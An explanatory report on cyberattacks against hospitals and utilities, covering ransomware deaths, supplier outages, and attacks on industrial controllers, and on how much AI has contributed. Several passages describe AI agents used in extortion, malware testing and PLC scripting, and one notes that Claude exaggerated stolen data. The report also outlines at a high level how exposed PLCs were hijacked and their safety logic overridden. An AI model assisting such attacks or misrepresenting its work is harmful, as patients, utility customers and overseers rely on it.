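A hospital that loses its computers rarely closes completely, but its staff go back to paper and telephones, and nearly everything takes longer. SecureWorld (2024) describes how this endangers patients. Staff carry laboratory results by hand, so treatment starts later. Doctors may not know which medicines a patient takes or is allergic to. Nurses can no longer monitor patients remotely and may miss a sudden change in their condition. The hospital may also send ambulances elsewhere, which adds travel time for people with heart attacks and strokes.

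Ransomware attacks on hospitals vary greatly in severity. According to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*, nearly 75% of those on US hospitals between 2016 and 2021 affected care in some way. *Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, cites news reports of much worse cases. One attack disabled a Vermont hospital's chemotherapy equipment. During another, in 2022, emergency nurses in Washington state reportedly called 911 for help because they had more patients than they could look after.

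### Do patients die?

The same three researchers, all at the University of Minnesota, measured what ransomware does to patients. They built a database of attacks on US healthcare providers from 2016 to 2021 and linked it to the bills hospitals send to Medicare, the government insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. In the database, 74 attacks affected a total of 163 hospitals.

The simplest method would be to compare patients who were in hospital on the day of an attack with patients who had left shortly before it. This would exaggerate the harm, because people with long stays are more likely to be in hospital on any given day, and they tend to be sicker. The researchers therefore made the same comparison at hospitals that were not under attack and subtracted one difference from the other:

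effect of attack = (death rate during − death rate before, at attacked hospitals) − (death rate during − death rate before, at other hospitals)

Suppose 3% of the earlier patients died in each group of hospitals, and that among patients present on the day of the attack, 5% died at the attacked hospitals and 4% at the others. The death rate then rose by two percentage points at the attacked hospitals and by one at the others, so the attack accounts for one percentage point of the rise.

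Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) published the final version in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), in-hospital deaths rose by 34 to 38% among patients already admitted when an attack began. The number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks.

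SecureWorld describes the change as a rise from about three deaths per 100 Medicare inpatients to four. The researchers estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years, or a little less than one per attack on average. The full toll is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out patients with other insurance or none.

In the earlier working paper, the estimated rise in deaths depended on the comparison group. It was 36.0% compared with hospitals attacked later and 20.7% compared with other hospitals in the same state, and the second result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Neither comparison showed a rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. The attacks may have brought forward some deaths that would have happened within weeks anyway, or the effect may be harder to detect over a longer period, in which more patients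 die for unrelated reasons.

However, McGlave and colleagues found larger effects, as they would expect, in the 31 attacks for which news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care. In-hospital deaths rose by 36 to 55% in those attacks, and by 62 to 73% among Black patients, which fits other research on who suffers most when hospitals are under strain.

These attacks all happened before criminals had coding agents, so the study can't show whether AI makes an attack worse. It does give a rough idea of how much harm each additional attack does.

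### What happens at the hospitals nearby?

When attacked hospitals could not treat patients, most of those patients went elsewhere. McGlave and colleagues found that emergency visits across the surrounding region did not fall and deaths at neighbouring hospitals did not rise.

In May 2021, ransomware disrupted a San Diego health system for four weeks. Its four hospitals handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined the strain on two neighbouring emergency departments, which belonged to another health system that was not attacked. It compared the four weeks of the attack with the four weeks before and the four weeks after.

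| At the two nearby emergency departments | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals in four weeks | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left before a clinician saw them | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Median stay in the department before admission | 10.2 hours | 13.7 hours | 11.3 hours |
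| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

The departments coped well with the most urgent cases. They diagnosed more than twice as many strokes as before, yet stroke patients waited no longer for a brain scan. The 360 people who gave up and left are a greater concern, because nobody knows how many of them needed treatment.

The study had no comparison group, and visits stayed above their earlier level after the attack ended, so some of the increase may have had another cause, such as people returning to hospitals as the pandemic eased. Dameff and colleagues also measured delays but did not measure deaths.

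If an attacker used agents to disable several hospitals in the same area in one week, the remaining hospitals might have little spare capacity to take their patients, and the harm could grow faster than the number of attacks. We can't estimate how much faster from either study, because most of the neighbouring hospitals in both were working normally.

### How one supplier's failure reaches many hospitals

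An attacker can also disrupt many hospitals by breaking into a single company they all depend on. In June 2024, ransomware disabled Synnovis, which tested blood for several large hospitals and many family doctors in south-east London. The laboratory could no longer match patients with donated blood as quickly as usual, so doctors had to use more type O blood, which is safe for most patients. The National Health Service appealed for donors.

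The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. In 2025, one of them, King's College Hospital, said a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. It named a long wait for a blood test result as one of several contributing factors.

Change Healthcare, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, handles insurance claims and prescription checks for much of the American health system. After ransomware struck it in February 2024, hospitals could still treat patients, but many couldn't collect payment, and pharmacies couldn't confirm what a patient's insurance would cover. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 94% reported financial damage and 74% reported direct effects on patient care.

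UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that the intruders had used stolen credentials to log in to a remote-access system that did not require multi-factor authentication. No public evidence links either attack to AI. But getting into Change Healthcare was no harder than what the low-skilled firewall attacker did with AI's help in 2026. Counting only the organisations that attackers break into therefore underestimates the number of hospitals at risk.

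### Where investigators have found AI

In the best-known case with healthcare victims, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2025, a criminal used Claude Code in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The agent looked for ways in, collected passwords and helped the criminal move through the victims' networks.

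It also helped decide which files to steal, studied the victims' finances to suggest how much each could pay, and wrote alarming ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. CivAI's *AI is Changing the Economics of Cybercrime* reports Anthropic's view that a lone criminal with agents can now do in weeks what used to take a team months.

The criminal threatened to publish the stolen files but did not lock them, so the healthcare victims could presumably keep treating patients. The campaign is therefore better evidence that AI can help criminals steal medical records than that it can help them shut down a hospital.

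A case from May 2026 connects agents with ransomware more directly. *AI Security 2026* (2026), by the security company Sophos, describes an attacker who was running about a dozen agents inside a customer's network. The agents wrote malicious software, tested it against three security products and improved it after each test. The attacker later used the results to deploy ransomware and steal data. Sophos said the techniques were not new, but its investigators found the agents at work, so they did not have to guess whether the attacker had used AI.

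The evidence on 3AM, a ransomware group, is less direct. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes an investigation that the security company Bitdefender published in November 2026. An attacker working with the group broke into a school in the UK and then linked its network to those of other schools in the same organisation. Apart from the program that locked the files, the attacker relied mostly on tools that come with Windows.

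Bitdefender inferred from the timing that AI was involved. When a command failed, the next attempt followed 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. A person would normally need longer to rewrite a command. The attacker paused for several minutes between tasks. This pattern suggests that a person chose each task and a model revised the commands that failed. Some commands also contained the kind of mistake a model makes when it generates commands without looking up the documentation.

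Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, reported that the attackers had relied heavily on AI. This is plausible, but Bitdefender never saw the model and could not rule out that a person was copying commands and results between a chatbot and the school's network. The timing evidence also comes from only nine retries.

The same method could work against a hospital group. Many groups have grown through mergers and run several separate networks on ordinary office software. Linking these networks is tedious, and one wrong detail makes the whole attempt fail, so the work suits an AI agent. The new links also give defenders a chance to catch the intruder. Baciu points out that organisations rarely create such links, so an alert for them would raise few false alarms.

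### What the 84% figure counts

These few cases are hard to reconcile with an October 2026 CBS News headline, *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. The figure comes from the *Ransomware Risk Report*, an annual survey by Semperis, a company that sells protection for identity systems, which control who can log in to a network. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack. The 84% is therefore a share of the victims who answered, although CBS News, in its headline, and Semperis, in its own summary, both present it as a share of attacks.

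"Linked" seems to cover two different things. In the survey, 40% of respondents said they had suffered an AI-based attack, and 44% said attackers had exploited the respondents' own AI agents or systems. These add up to 84%, so the headline figure probably combines them. An intruder who tricks a company's AI assistant into handing over files is exploiting the company's AI but doesn't need to use any other AI. The share of respondents who reported that attackers used their own AI may therefore be closer to 40%.

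Even that number is based on what people believed. Bitdefender's specialists could read the 3AM attacker's commands but could only infer that a model was involved, and most victims have less evidence. A well-written deceptive email, for example, could come from a model or from a criminal who writes well.

Semperis surveyed only organisations that attackers had successfully broken into, so its results can't show whether AI makes attacks more likely to succeed. A victim could reasonably call an attack AI-based even if the criminal only used a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email that would have fooled the victim anyway.

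Surveys with different questions produce very different numbers. In a survey by the security company Proofpoint, 65% of ransomware victims thought AI had made the attack on them more effective (Palmer, 2026, *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*). IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) says that just over a quarter of organisations worldwide reported AI-generated attacks. IBM also reported a 56% rise in AI-driven attacks over the year, so these attacks may well be becoming more common, even if nobody knows how common they are.

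Some of the security companies describe AI's role more cautiously than the headlines about their reports do. In Greenberg (2026), *AI Enhanced Two Thirds of Ransomware Attacks*, Proofpoint's Ryan Kalember says that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware" but has improved the attacks that lead to it, such as deceptive emails and password theft. TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025* (2026) cites the security company Malwarebytes, which found that intrusions by people at a keyboard "still dominated" in 2025.

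### Why hospitals rarely say whether AI was involved

Two small US hospitals had serious computer failures on or around 9 November 2026. One of them, the 25-bed Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire, turned ambulances away, cancelled major elective surgery and suspended non-urgent laboratory tests and scans. Topping, who reported the failure in *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident* (2026), asked the hospital twice whether the cause was a cyberattack. The hospital did not answer the question in its first reply, and in its second, on 11 November, it said only that it was still investigating.

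Ridgecrest Regional Hospital in California was more open, saying that it had taken its systems offline to investigate a cyber incident. Topping (2026), in *Ridgecrest Regional Hospital in California takes systems offline after cyber incident*, reported that the hospital's pharmacy could not process new prescriptions or refills for part of the day and then had a large backlog. A group called ScarlettGroup claimed to have the hospital's patient, staff and financial records, but nobody had independently verified this.

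Neither hospital said in its early statements whether the attackers used AI, and the hospitals may never find out. An attacker's model runs on the attacker's computers or an AI company's, so the victim sees only the commands that arrive. Hospitals also have legal reasons to say little during an investigation.

Most of what the public knows about AI in real attacks therefore comes from AI developers and from files that careless attackers sometimes leave on public servers. Developers can read the logs of accounts they have banned, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine and leaves no files exposed may leave no evidence of AI use. The confirmed cases are probably only some of the real ones, but there is no good way to estimate how many are missing.

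### What criminals still have to do themselves

After a break-in, extortionists still have to negotiate with the hospital, collect the payment and turn it into money they can spend.

Many gangs divide this work. In ransomware-as-a-service, operators write the malicious software and affiliates pay to use it in their own attacks. The operators often run the websites through which victims negotiate and pay, so affiliates don't need every skill an attack requires.

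Ransom payments have grown a great deal. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* notes that a Hollywood hospital paid $17,000 in 2016, in the first widely publicised attack of this kind. Sophos' *ランサムウェアの現状 2026 年版* (2026), the Japanese edition of *The State of Ransomware 2026*, reports a median payment of $769,000 in a survey of organisations in many industries, down from $1 million a year earlier. About half of those who paid negotiated a lower sum than the criminals first demanded.

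Estimates of how many victims pay differ widely. Semperis found that 59% paid, down from 78% in 2024. Financier Worldwide's *Ransomware continues to pose biggest cyber threat* describes a report that found 24% paid in 2025, up from 14% the year before. The two estimates moved in opposite directions, probably because the reports cover different groups of victims.

A rough estimate of what a successful attack brings in is:

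expected income = share of victims who pay × typical payment

If each payment is $769,000, a gang would receive an average of about $185,000 per victim if 24% of victims pay and $454,000 if 59% do. A small hospital would probably pay much less. Even so, an attempt is cheap by comparison, at $42 in model fees in AISI's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A gang with capable agents is more likely to be limited by its people's time than by the price of the AI.

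Suppose the agents break into 50 hospitals in a month, and each negotiation takes a skilled criminal 40 hours. Negotiating with all of them would take 2,000 hours, or about 12 people working full time. With three negotiators, the gang could deal with only 12 hospitals that month. More agents would not increase its income until it found more negotiators or automated their work.

A model could probably take over part of that work, since Claude was already suggesting prices and writing ransom notes in 2025. But in the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude exaggerated what it had stolen. A hospital that catches one false claim has less reason to believe the extortionist's other threats, so a person would probably still check what the model writes.

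Newer gangs may also struggle to win a victim's trust because they can't point to earlier victims who got their files back. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) summarises more than 800 incidents that the security firm S-RM handled in 2025 and describes the ransomware business as expanding, splitting up and becoming less predictable.

Laundering the payment is harder to hand to an agent. Criminals usually demand cryptocurrency, which investigators can often follow because every transfer appears in a public record. CSIS's *Who Pays?* notes that Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, paid hackers $4.4 million in 2021. The US Justice Department recovered about $2.3 million of it within weeks. Software can move cryptocurrency between accounts, but the gang usually also needs an exchange, a broker or someone willing to open a bank account. Any of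 these can freeze or steal the money, and the people involved can be arrested.

Criminals also cheat each other. UnitedHealth paid about $22 million after the attack on Change Healthcare, and the gang's leaders apparently disappeared with all of it. The affiliate who claimed to have carried out the attack said they had received nothing and still had the data. A second group soon demanded another payment.

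Victims are also recovering faster. In a 2025 survey reported by the trade magazine 24x7, nearly 60% of attacked healthcare providers had recovered within a week, up from 21% a year earlier. Criminals have less power over a hospital that can quickly restore its locked files, which may be one reason gangs now rely on other kinds of pressure. In Semperis' survey, 37% of organisations said attackers had threatened employees' relatives or friends. ScarlettGroup's listing for Ridgecrest included what looked like surveillance photographs.

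All this limits what criminals can earn more than it limits the harm they can do. A hospital's outage begins when its systems go down, before any negotiation. If the gang with three negotiators locks the files of all 50 hospitals, all 50 lose access to their records, including the 38 that have nobody to negotiate with. An experienced gang has little reason to attack more victims than it can collect from, but a newcomer may not realise how much work the negotiations take, and a politically motivated attacker doesn't need to be paid.

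## What have cyberattacks done to power plants and utilities, and has AI been used in them?

Most of the publicly known attacks on utilities in 2026 appear to have been political, so the attackers had no ransom to negotiate and could move straight to the next target. Several US towns lost water pressure, and a small British power plant was idle for four days. Two earlier attacks that investigators did not attribute to AI make it easier to judge what AI contributed.

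### Ukraine in 2015 and Poland in 2025

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. Months earlier, they had sent deceptive emails to office staff, stolen passwords for remote access and studied the control systems. On the day of the attack, they used the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations. They also damaged the devices that relayed commands to the substations, so operators couldn't close the breakers from the control room.

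Crews drove out and closed the breakers by hand, and the power was back within about six hours, though the companies had to run parts of their networks manually for much longer. In 2020, the US charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. The operation took a skilled team months and fits the two stages that Assante and Lee described, with a long period of spying followed by an attack designed for particular installations.

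The attack on Poland in December 2025 hit renewable energy plants, a combined heat and power plant and a manufacturer. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reports that the attacker got in through vulnerable internet-facing devices. The attacker then released a wiper, a program that destroys data, and damaged remote terminal units, which pass readings and commands between a site and its control centre. Grid operators could no longer monitor or control the affected sites, but the plants kept generating and customers did not lose electricity or heat. The damage to the remote units could outlast the intrusion because they need to be repaired or replaced.

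Poland's cyber emergency team, CERT Polska, found that the attacker's infrastructure overlapped with that of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which US prosecutors have linked to Russia's security service. OT-ISAC, which shares warnings among industrial operators, cautions in its *Energy Sector Threat Advisory* (2026) that the overlap does not definitively identify the attacker.

### The Iranian campaign against exposed controllers

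In the best documented campaign of 2026, hackers affiliated with Iran disrupted programmable logic controllers (PLCs) at water, energy and local government organisations. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which the FBI and six other agencies issued in April and updated on 22 July, describes attacks going back to at least March. The targets had connected their PLCs directly to the internet, so the hackers didn't need to break into an office network first. They rented servers, ran the manufacturers' own programming software on them and connected to poorly configured PLCs much as an engineer would.

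The hackers copied the PLCs' project files, which contain the programs the controllers run, and then changed or deleted parts of them. At one US site, they kept the logic that ran the process but added instructions that overrode its safe operating limits. Their changes also disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without warning to the operators. They altered the data on operators' displays as well.

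An intruder who can rewrite the controller's program can delete its protective rules, such as the forced cooling that hindered AI models in PLCBench. A separate safety system would still work, but a small waterworks may not have one.

The reported consequences were milder than one might expect from these changes. The FBI said a few organisations had suffered operational disruption and financial losses. The agencies attributed the campaign to a group affiliated with Iran and thought it had escalated in response to Iran's hostilities with the US and Israel.

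They also pointed to similar attacks by CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Starting in November 2023, the group compromised at least 75 Israeli-made PLCs in the US and replaced their control programs. According to an earlier FBI advisory, the hackers left a message on the screens declaring all equipment made in Israel a target.

Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting*, published on 30 November 2026, describes the group's attacks on water, wastewater and energy organisations in the US and the UK, and its shift from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls. Unit 42 studied the period from February 2025 to August 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign* (2026), so much of the activity seems to be what the US agencies had already described. Counting it as a second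 wave would therefore be a mistake, although Geller (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, presented it as a new campaign.

Unit 42 mainly added detail about the group's preparations. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) reports that the group used more than 65 rented servers and had leased some of them over two years before US agencies exposed the campaign. At least some of the preparation therefore predates the coding agents of 2026. Unit 42 also thought the hackers had probably used standard engineering software, which makes their traffic look like an engineer's normal work.

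The Hacker News also links the group to attacks in October on refrigeration controllers in hundreds of French supermarkets. The hackers forced units into continuous heating and defrosting to spoil the food. Warming a freezer is an obvious way to ruin its contents, so the attackers needed far less knowledge of the process than they would at a power station.

The FBI's account of the hackers' methods does not mention AI, and none of the published methods required it. However, the group has used AI before. In October 2024, OpenAI reported that accounts linked to CyberAv3ngers had asked ChatGPT about default passwords for industrial devices and for help with scripts. OpenAI judged that ChatGPT gave them little they could not have got from ordinary tools. The group may well have used better models since then, but that is a guess.

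### The attacks on US water systems

A wave of attacks on water utilities began within days of the July update. Cybersecurity Dive reported that hackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July, and that the attacks affected utilities in at least 12 states.

The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), published jointly with the US Environmental Protection Agency on 30 July, describes how the hackers reached PLCs over the internet and changed their network addresses and passwords. After that, the utilities' staff could not monitor or control the devices remotely. At least one organisation also found changes to its PLC programs at several sites.

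The effects depended on what each PLC did and whether staff could run the equipment by hand. If a PLC only monitored a tank, the utility might lose just the water level reading, but losing a PLC that controlled equipment could have worse effects. Utilities reported flooding and loss of pressure to the FBI. When pressure falls, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so officials may tell residents to boil their water even if nobody has tampered with the water treatment.

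Most of the known disruptions were short. Clayton County in Georgia issued a boil-water notice after an attack on 27 July and restored service within a few hours, once tests showed the water was safe. In New Jersey, staff at two utilities switched to manual operation without interrupting service to customers. But CISA (2026) also reported sustained manual operation, which can strain a utility with few staff even if its customers notice nothing.

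SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) gives the best public figure for the scale of these attacks. CISA observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector during July, most often PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem. The figure counts targeted systems, not all of which necessarily failed. CISA urged even well-protected utilities to check for such modems, because a contractor may have installed one without documenting it. The FBI said contractors often give several customers similar equipment and settings, which may let attackers reuse a successful attack on other customers.

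Responsibility for the attacks is less clear. A group called APT Iran claimed the Minnesota attacks and said it was working with CyberAv3ngers. It also claimed access to power grids and telecommunications systems, which would be much more serious if true. Defense One (2026) reported in August that some US officials suspected hackers linked to Iran but that CISA had not publicly attributed the attacks. Minnesota officials were not sure that a single group had carried out all of them. By December, Geller was attributing the water attacks to the CyberAv3ngers hackers, which is more definite than the official position in August.

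In CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, Nikita Shah also considers Iran the likely culprit but argues that the attacks were neither strategic nor well planned. Shah thinks the hackers chose easy targets, mainly to spread fear and make Iran look powerful. IntelFusions, by contrast, concluded from Unit 42's research that the hackers had not improvised. If CyberAv3ngers was responsible, both views could be partly right, because a group can spend years preparing servers and software and still choose its victims by searching for whatever is exposed that week.

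Neither the FBI's notice nor CISA's alert of 30 July mentions AI. The number of victims isn't good evidence that the attackers used AI, since CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 devices in its earlier campaign, and an ordinary script can repeat the same change on many similar PLCs.

The suspicion that AI was involved comes mainly from press coverage. In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, Sabin (2026) linked the water attacks to a US warning about AI-generated scripts, saying the scripts targeted a device that played a key role in those attacks. But those scripts were for Siemens PLCs, whereas the FBI's notice of 30 July concerns two series of Rockwell Automation PLCs, and the FBI had seen this behaviour only on those. The hackers may still have used AI, but the warning is weak evidence that they did.

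### Four days without a small British power plant

The Telegraph reported on 22 August that hackers affiliated with the Iranian regime had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. A government spokesperson confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" and said it had never put the wider energy system at risk (Stan, 2026, *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*). The government did not name the plant or blame anyone. Stan's article and CBS News' *Iran-linked hackers blamed for taking down U.K. power plant for first time* (2026) both rely on press reports for the claim about Iran.

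The Financial Times described the site as a peaker plant, which runs only when demand is high or other supplies fall short. Britain has dozens of these, and many run for only a few hours a week. A plant that runs for five hours a week would normally generate for about three hours in any four days, so the grid may have lost very little electricity from this shutdown. An attack would matter more if it stopped many such plants on a cold evening when the grid needed them. Dan Bird of the security company Horizon3.ai warned that the next attack might hit several small operators at once (Zorz, 2026, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*).

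The Record's *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack* reports that no customers lost power. It quotes Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks, who has worked at power plants and called the attack a "major escalation" from the attacks on water utilities. He said a capable attacker who understood such a plant could do real damage, especially after reaching the main control system for a turbine or boiler. He also mentioned reports of an unsecured programmable logic controller (PLC).

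But the attackers may have had no such understanding. James Griffiths, a former adviser to the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told Zorz that nothing had been made public about how the attack happened. The public does not know whether the hackers stopped the plant or the operators shut it down as a precaution, as officials at the University of Mississippi Medical Center did with some of its network. The shutdown may have lasted four days because equipment was damaged or because operators checked the plant carefully before restarting it.

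Mueller told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents. Unit 42's later finding that CyberAv3ngers targeted energy organisations in the UK fits this view but does not prove it. Nobody has published evidence that the attackers used AI.

### AI-generated scripts for Siemens controllers

The most direct report from US agencies of AI use in attacks on PLCs is a warning that the NSA and four other agencies issued on 19 August. The warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), describes attackers who use AI to write and repeatedly revise scripts for attacking these PLCs. The attackers disguise the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools and use services that scan the internet to look for exposed devices.

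The scripts combine AI-written code with a public library for communicating with Siemens PLCs. This lets the attackers read and change the memory, settings and control programs of a PLC they can reach. They don't need a zero-day, because they rely on known flaws and on devices with default passwords or little login protection. In PLCBench, models attacking Siemens PLCs had little trouble reading data, so it is quite plausible that AI can help with this part of an attack.

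The agencies called the activity an active threat, but they described reconnaissance and preparation and reported no successful sabotage. They thought the attackers were probably testing scripts on particular PLC models and studying possible targets to disrupt later. The sectors most affected included energy, water, chemicals and food. The advisory also describes attackers writing to PLC memory, which can change how equipment behaves. The agencies said this might have been reconnaissance, a test or preparation for a later attack. They listed safety incidents and equipment damage among the possible outcomes.

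Some of the targeted PLCs were designed for safety functions, so the attackers might be able to disable a plant's safety system as well as its ordinary controls.

The agencies did not name the attackers or say how many sites they had approached. They also did not explain in their technical account how they had recognised the scripts as AI-generated. They may have had evidence they could not publish, such as the attackers' files or records from an AI company. Their statement is stronger evidence than a victim's impression that AI was involved, but outsiders can't check it.

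The attackers could also be the Iranian group from the April advisory, since one series of Siemens PLCs appears in both warnings. However, the agencies attributed only the earlier campaign to Iran, and these PLCs are so common that the overlap is weak evidence of a link.

### Switzerland's first confirmed attacks by AI agents

In late November, Switzerland confirmed its first five cyberattacks using AI agents. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four of the five succeeded, including two of the three aimed at operators of critical infrastructure. Florian Schütz, head of the country's National Cyber Security Centre, gave the figures to the broadcaster SRF.

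The agency's first notice described break-ins to IT systems, and the agency knew of no major disruptions. Nothing published suggests that the agents reached operational technology (OT). The agency did not name the victims, and critical infrastructure in Switzerland includes telecommunications as well as electricity and drinking water, so it is unclear whether any victim was a power company. The attackers are also unknown.

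Four of the five reported attempts succeeded, but the true success rate is probably lower, because victims came forward voluntarily and an organisation is less likely to report an attempt that its firewall blocked. The number of failed attacks could be in the hundreds.

According to the Swiss agency, agents often search for known flaws that organisations have not fixed, attack many targets in parallel and switch methods when defences respond. It also said the number of AI attack tools freely available online had nearly doubled since October. Many of these tools may have few users.

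Other European agencies reported similar activity in the same week. Italy's computer security incident response team said autonomous agents had broken into many systems within a few hours in cases it had observed directly. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which caused downtime on internet-facing services. None of these accounts describes an AI agent stopping a power plant or a waterworks.

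### Which of these attacks involved AI?

The table sorts the 2026 cases by the public evidence of AI use. "Confirmed" means a government agency has said the attackers used AI, even if outsiders have not been able to check this.

| AI use | Case | Effect | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Swiss attacks, November | Four break-ins, two of them at critical infrastructure operators, with no major disruption | Unknown |
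| Confirmed | Scripts for Siemens PLCs, August | Reconnaissance and preparation, with no reported sabotage | Attackers unnamed |
| Suspected, on weak evidence | US water systems, July | Loss of pressure, flooding, boil-water notices and manual operation | Iran suspected |
| Not shown | Exposed PLCs in several US sectors, from March | Altered control logic, disabled alarms, some disruption and financial loss | Iranian-affiliated group, according to US agencies |
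| Not shown | British power plant, July | Four-day shutdown, but nobody lost power | Iran, according to press reports |
| Not shown | US and UK water and energy organisations, February 2025 to August 2026 | Manipulated safety controls | CyberAv3ngers, according to Unit 42 |

The last case overlaps with the campaign against exposed PLCs and perhaps with the water attacks, so the table lists fewer than six separate operations.

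Nobody has shown that AI played a part in the attacks where equipment stopped or water pressure fell, and none of the attacks with confirmed AI use is known to have interrupted a utility's service. The attackers in the physical cases may not have needed AI, because the PLCs were so easy to reach. They may also have used it without being detected, since AI use is as hard to detect here as in attacks on hospitals, and many small utilities keep few records of who connected to their equipment.

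The two confirmed cases became known in August and November, after most of the physical attacks. Attackers who were still testing AI-written scripts in August may not have finished, so it is only modestly reassuring that no utility had suffered an AI-assisted outage by early December.

### Do attacks on utilities now take less skill?

The August advisory claimed that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop scripts for attacking industrial systems, but gave no measurements. Many specialists emphasise how old the weaknesses and methods are. Shah pointed to default passwords and equipment connected to the internet with no login check. The security company LevelBlue (2026) concluded that ordinary engineering tools, public information and poor settings can be enough to disrupt a utility, without advanced malware. The NCSC also saw familiar weaknesses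 in the recent AI-assisted attacks, but said that their speed, persistence and low cost were new.

These views mostly address different questions, since the specialists are describing the weaknesses and the agencies are describing the work it takes to exploit them. An attacker has to find a PLC, learn how to communicate with it, get or write a suitable tool and decide what to change. Scanning services made the first step easy long before AI agents existed. Mueller told Sabin that attackers might once have had to obtain the device or study its manuals before targeting it. AI probably saves the most time on that step.

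How much it saves depends on how many sites the attacker hits and what the attacker does at each one:

work per site = preparation / number of sites + work at each site

Suppose, with invented numbers, that learning about a type of PLC and writing a tool for it takes 200 hours, or 20 with AI. Changing a password then takes half an hour per site with or without AI, while rewriting a site's safety logic takes 40 hours by hand and four with AI. This example shows which attackers would benefit most.

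| Attacker and attack | Hours per site without AI | With AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, one site, changed password | 200.5 | 20.5 | About 10 times |
| Newcomer, 100 sites, changed passwords | 2.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 times |
| Experienced group with its tools ready, changed passwords | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| Experienced group with its tools ready, rewritten safety logic | 40 | 4 | 10 times |

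CyberAv3ngers had been attacking PLCs since 2023. If it carried out the July attacks on water systems, AI would have saved it little time, since changing passwords on exposed devices was already quick. The specialists' view fits those attacks well, but the agencies' claim is more convincing when the attacker is a newcomer who knows nothing about PLCs.

AI might also greatly help an experienced group that wants to do more than lock operators out. To override safety limits while the process appears to run normally, an attacker has to read an unfamiliar control program, work out what each part does and change it without breaking the rest. Coding agents do similar work on ordinary software. The Iranian group did this to at least one US site, with no sign of AI use. If agents made the work ten times faster, the group could do it at many more sites.

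A tenfold gain may be an overestimate, though. In Forescout's study, Claude needed hours of expert help to adapt an attack on a PLC, and the models in PLCBench changed values in a controller's memory but did not rewrite its program.

Sabin quotes Diana Kelley of Noma Security, who said AI lowers the time, cost and expertise an attacker needs to exploit existing weaknesses, and Margaret Cunningham of Darktrace, who said it gives attackers more speed and reach. Both work for companies that sell security products, and neither put a number on the effect. The identity of the attackers in the August advisory would be more informative. If they are an established state group, the case would mainly show experts working faster. If they had never attacked industrial equipment before, it would be the best real-world evidence so far that AI is helping new attackers target power and water utilities.

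## Can hospitals and utilities fix software flaws before AI-equipped attackers use them?

Hospitals and utilities can fix many of the weaknesses attackers use by installing security updates, but they may have less time to do so than they used to. In *Attackers move swiftly to exploit flaws in OpenEMR*, Starks (2026) reported in early December that attackers began exploiting flaws in OpenEMR, an open-source medical records program, within 24 hours of their announcement. Around 100,000 medical providers use the program, according to Monitum OT's *Attackers exploit OpenEMR medical record flaws a day after disclosure* (2026). Test systems belonging to VulnCheck, the security company that announced the first flaws, recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses. A fix was available, but it protected only the providers that had already installed it.

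### How a fix helps attackers

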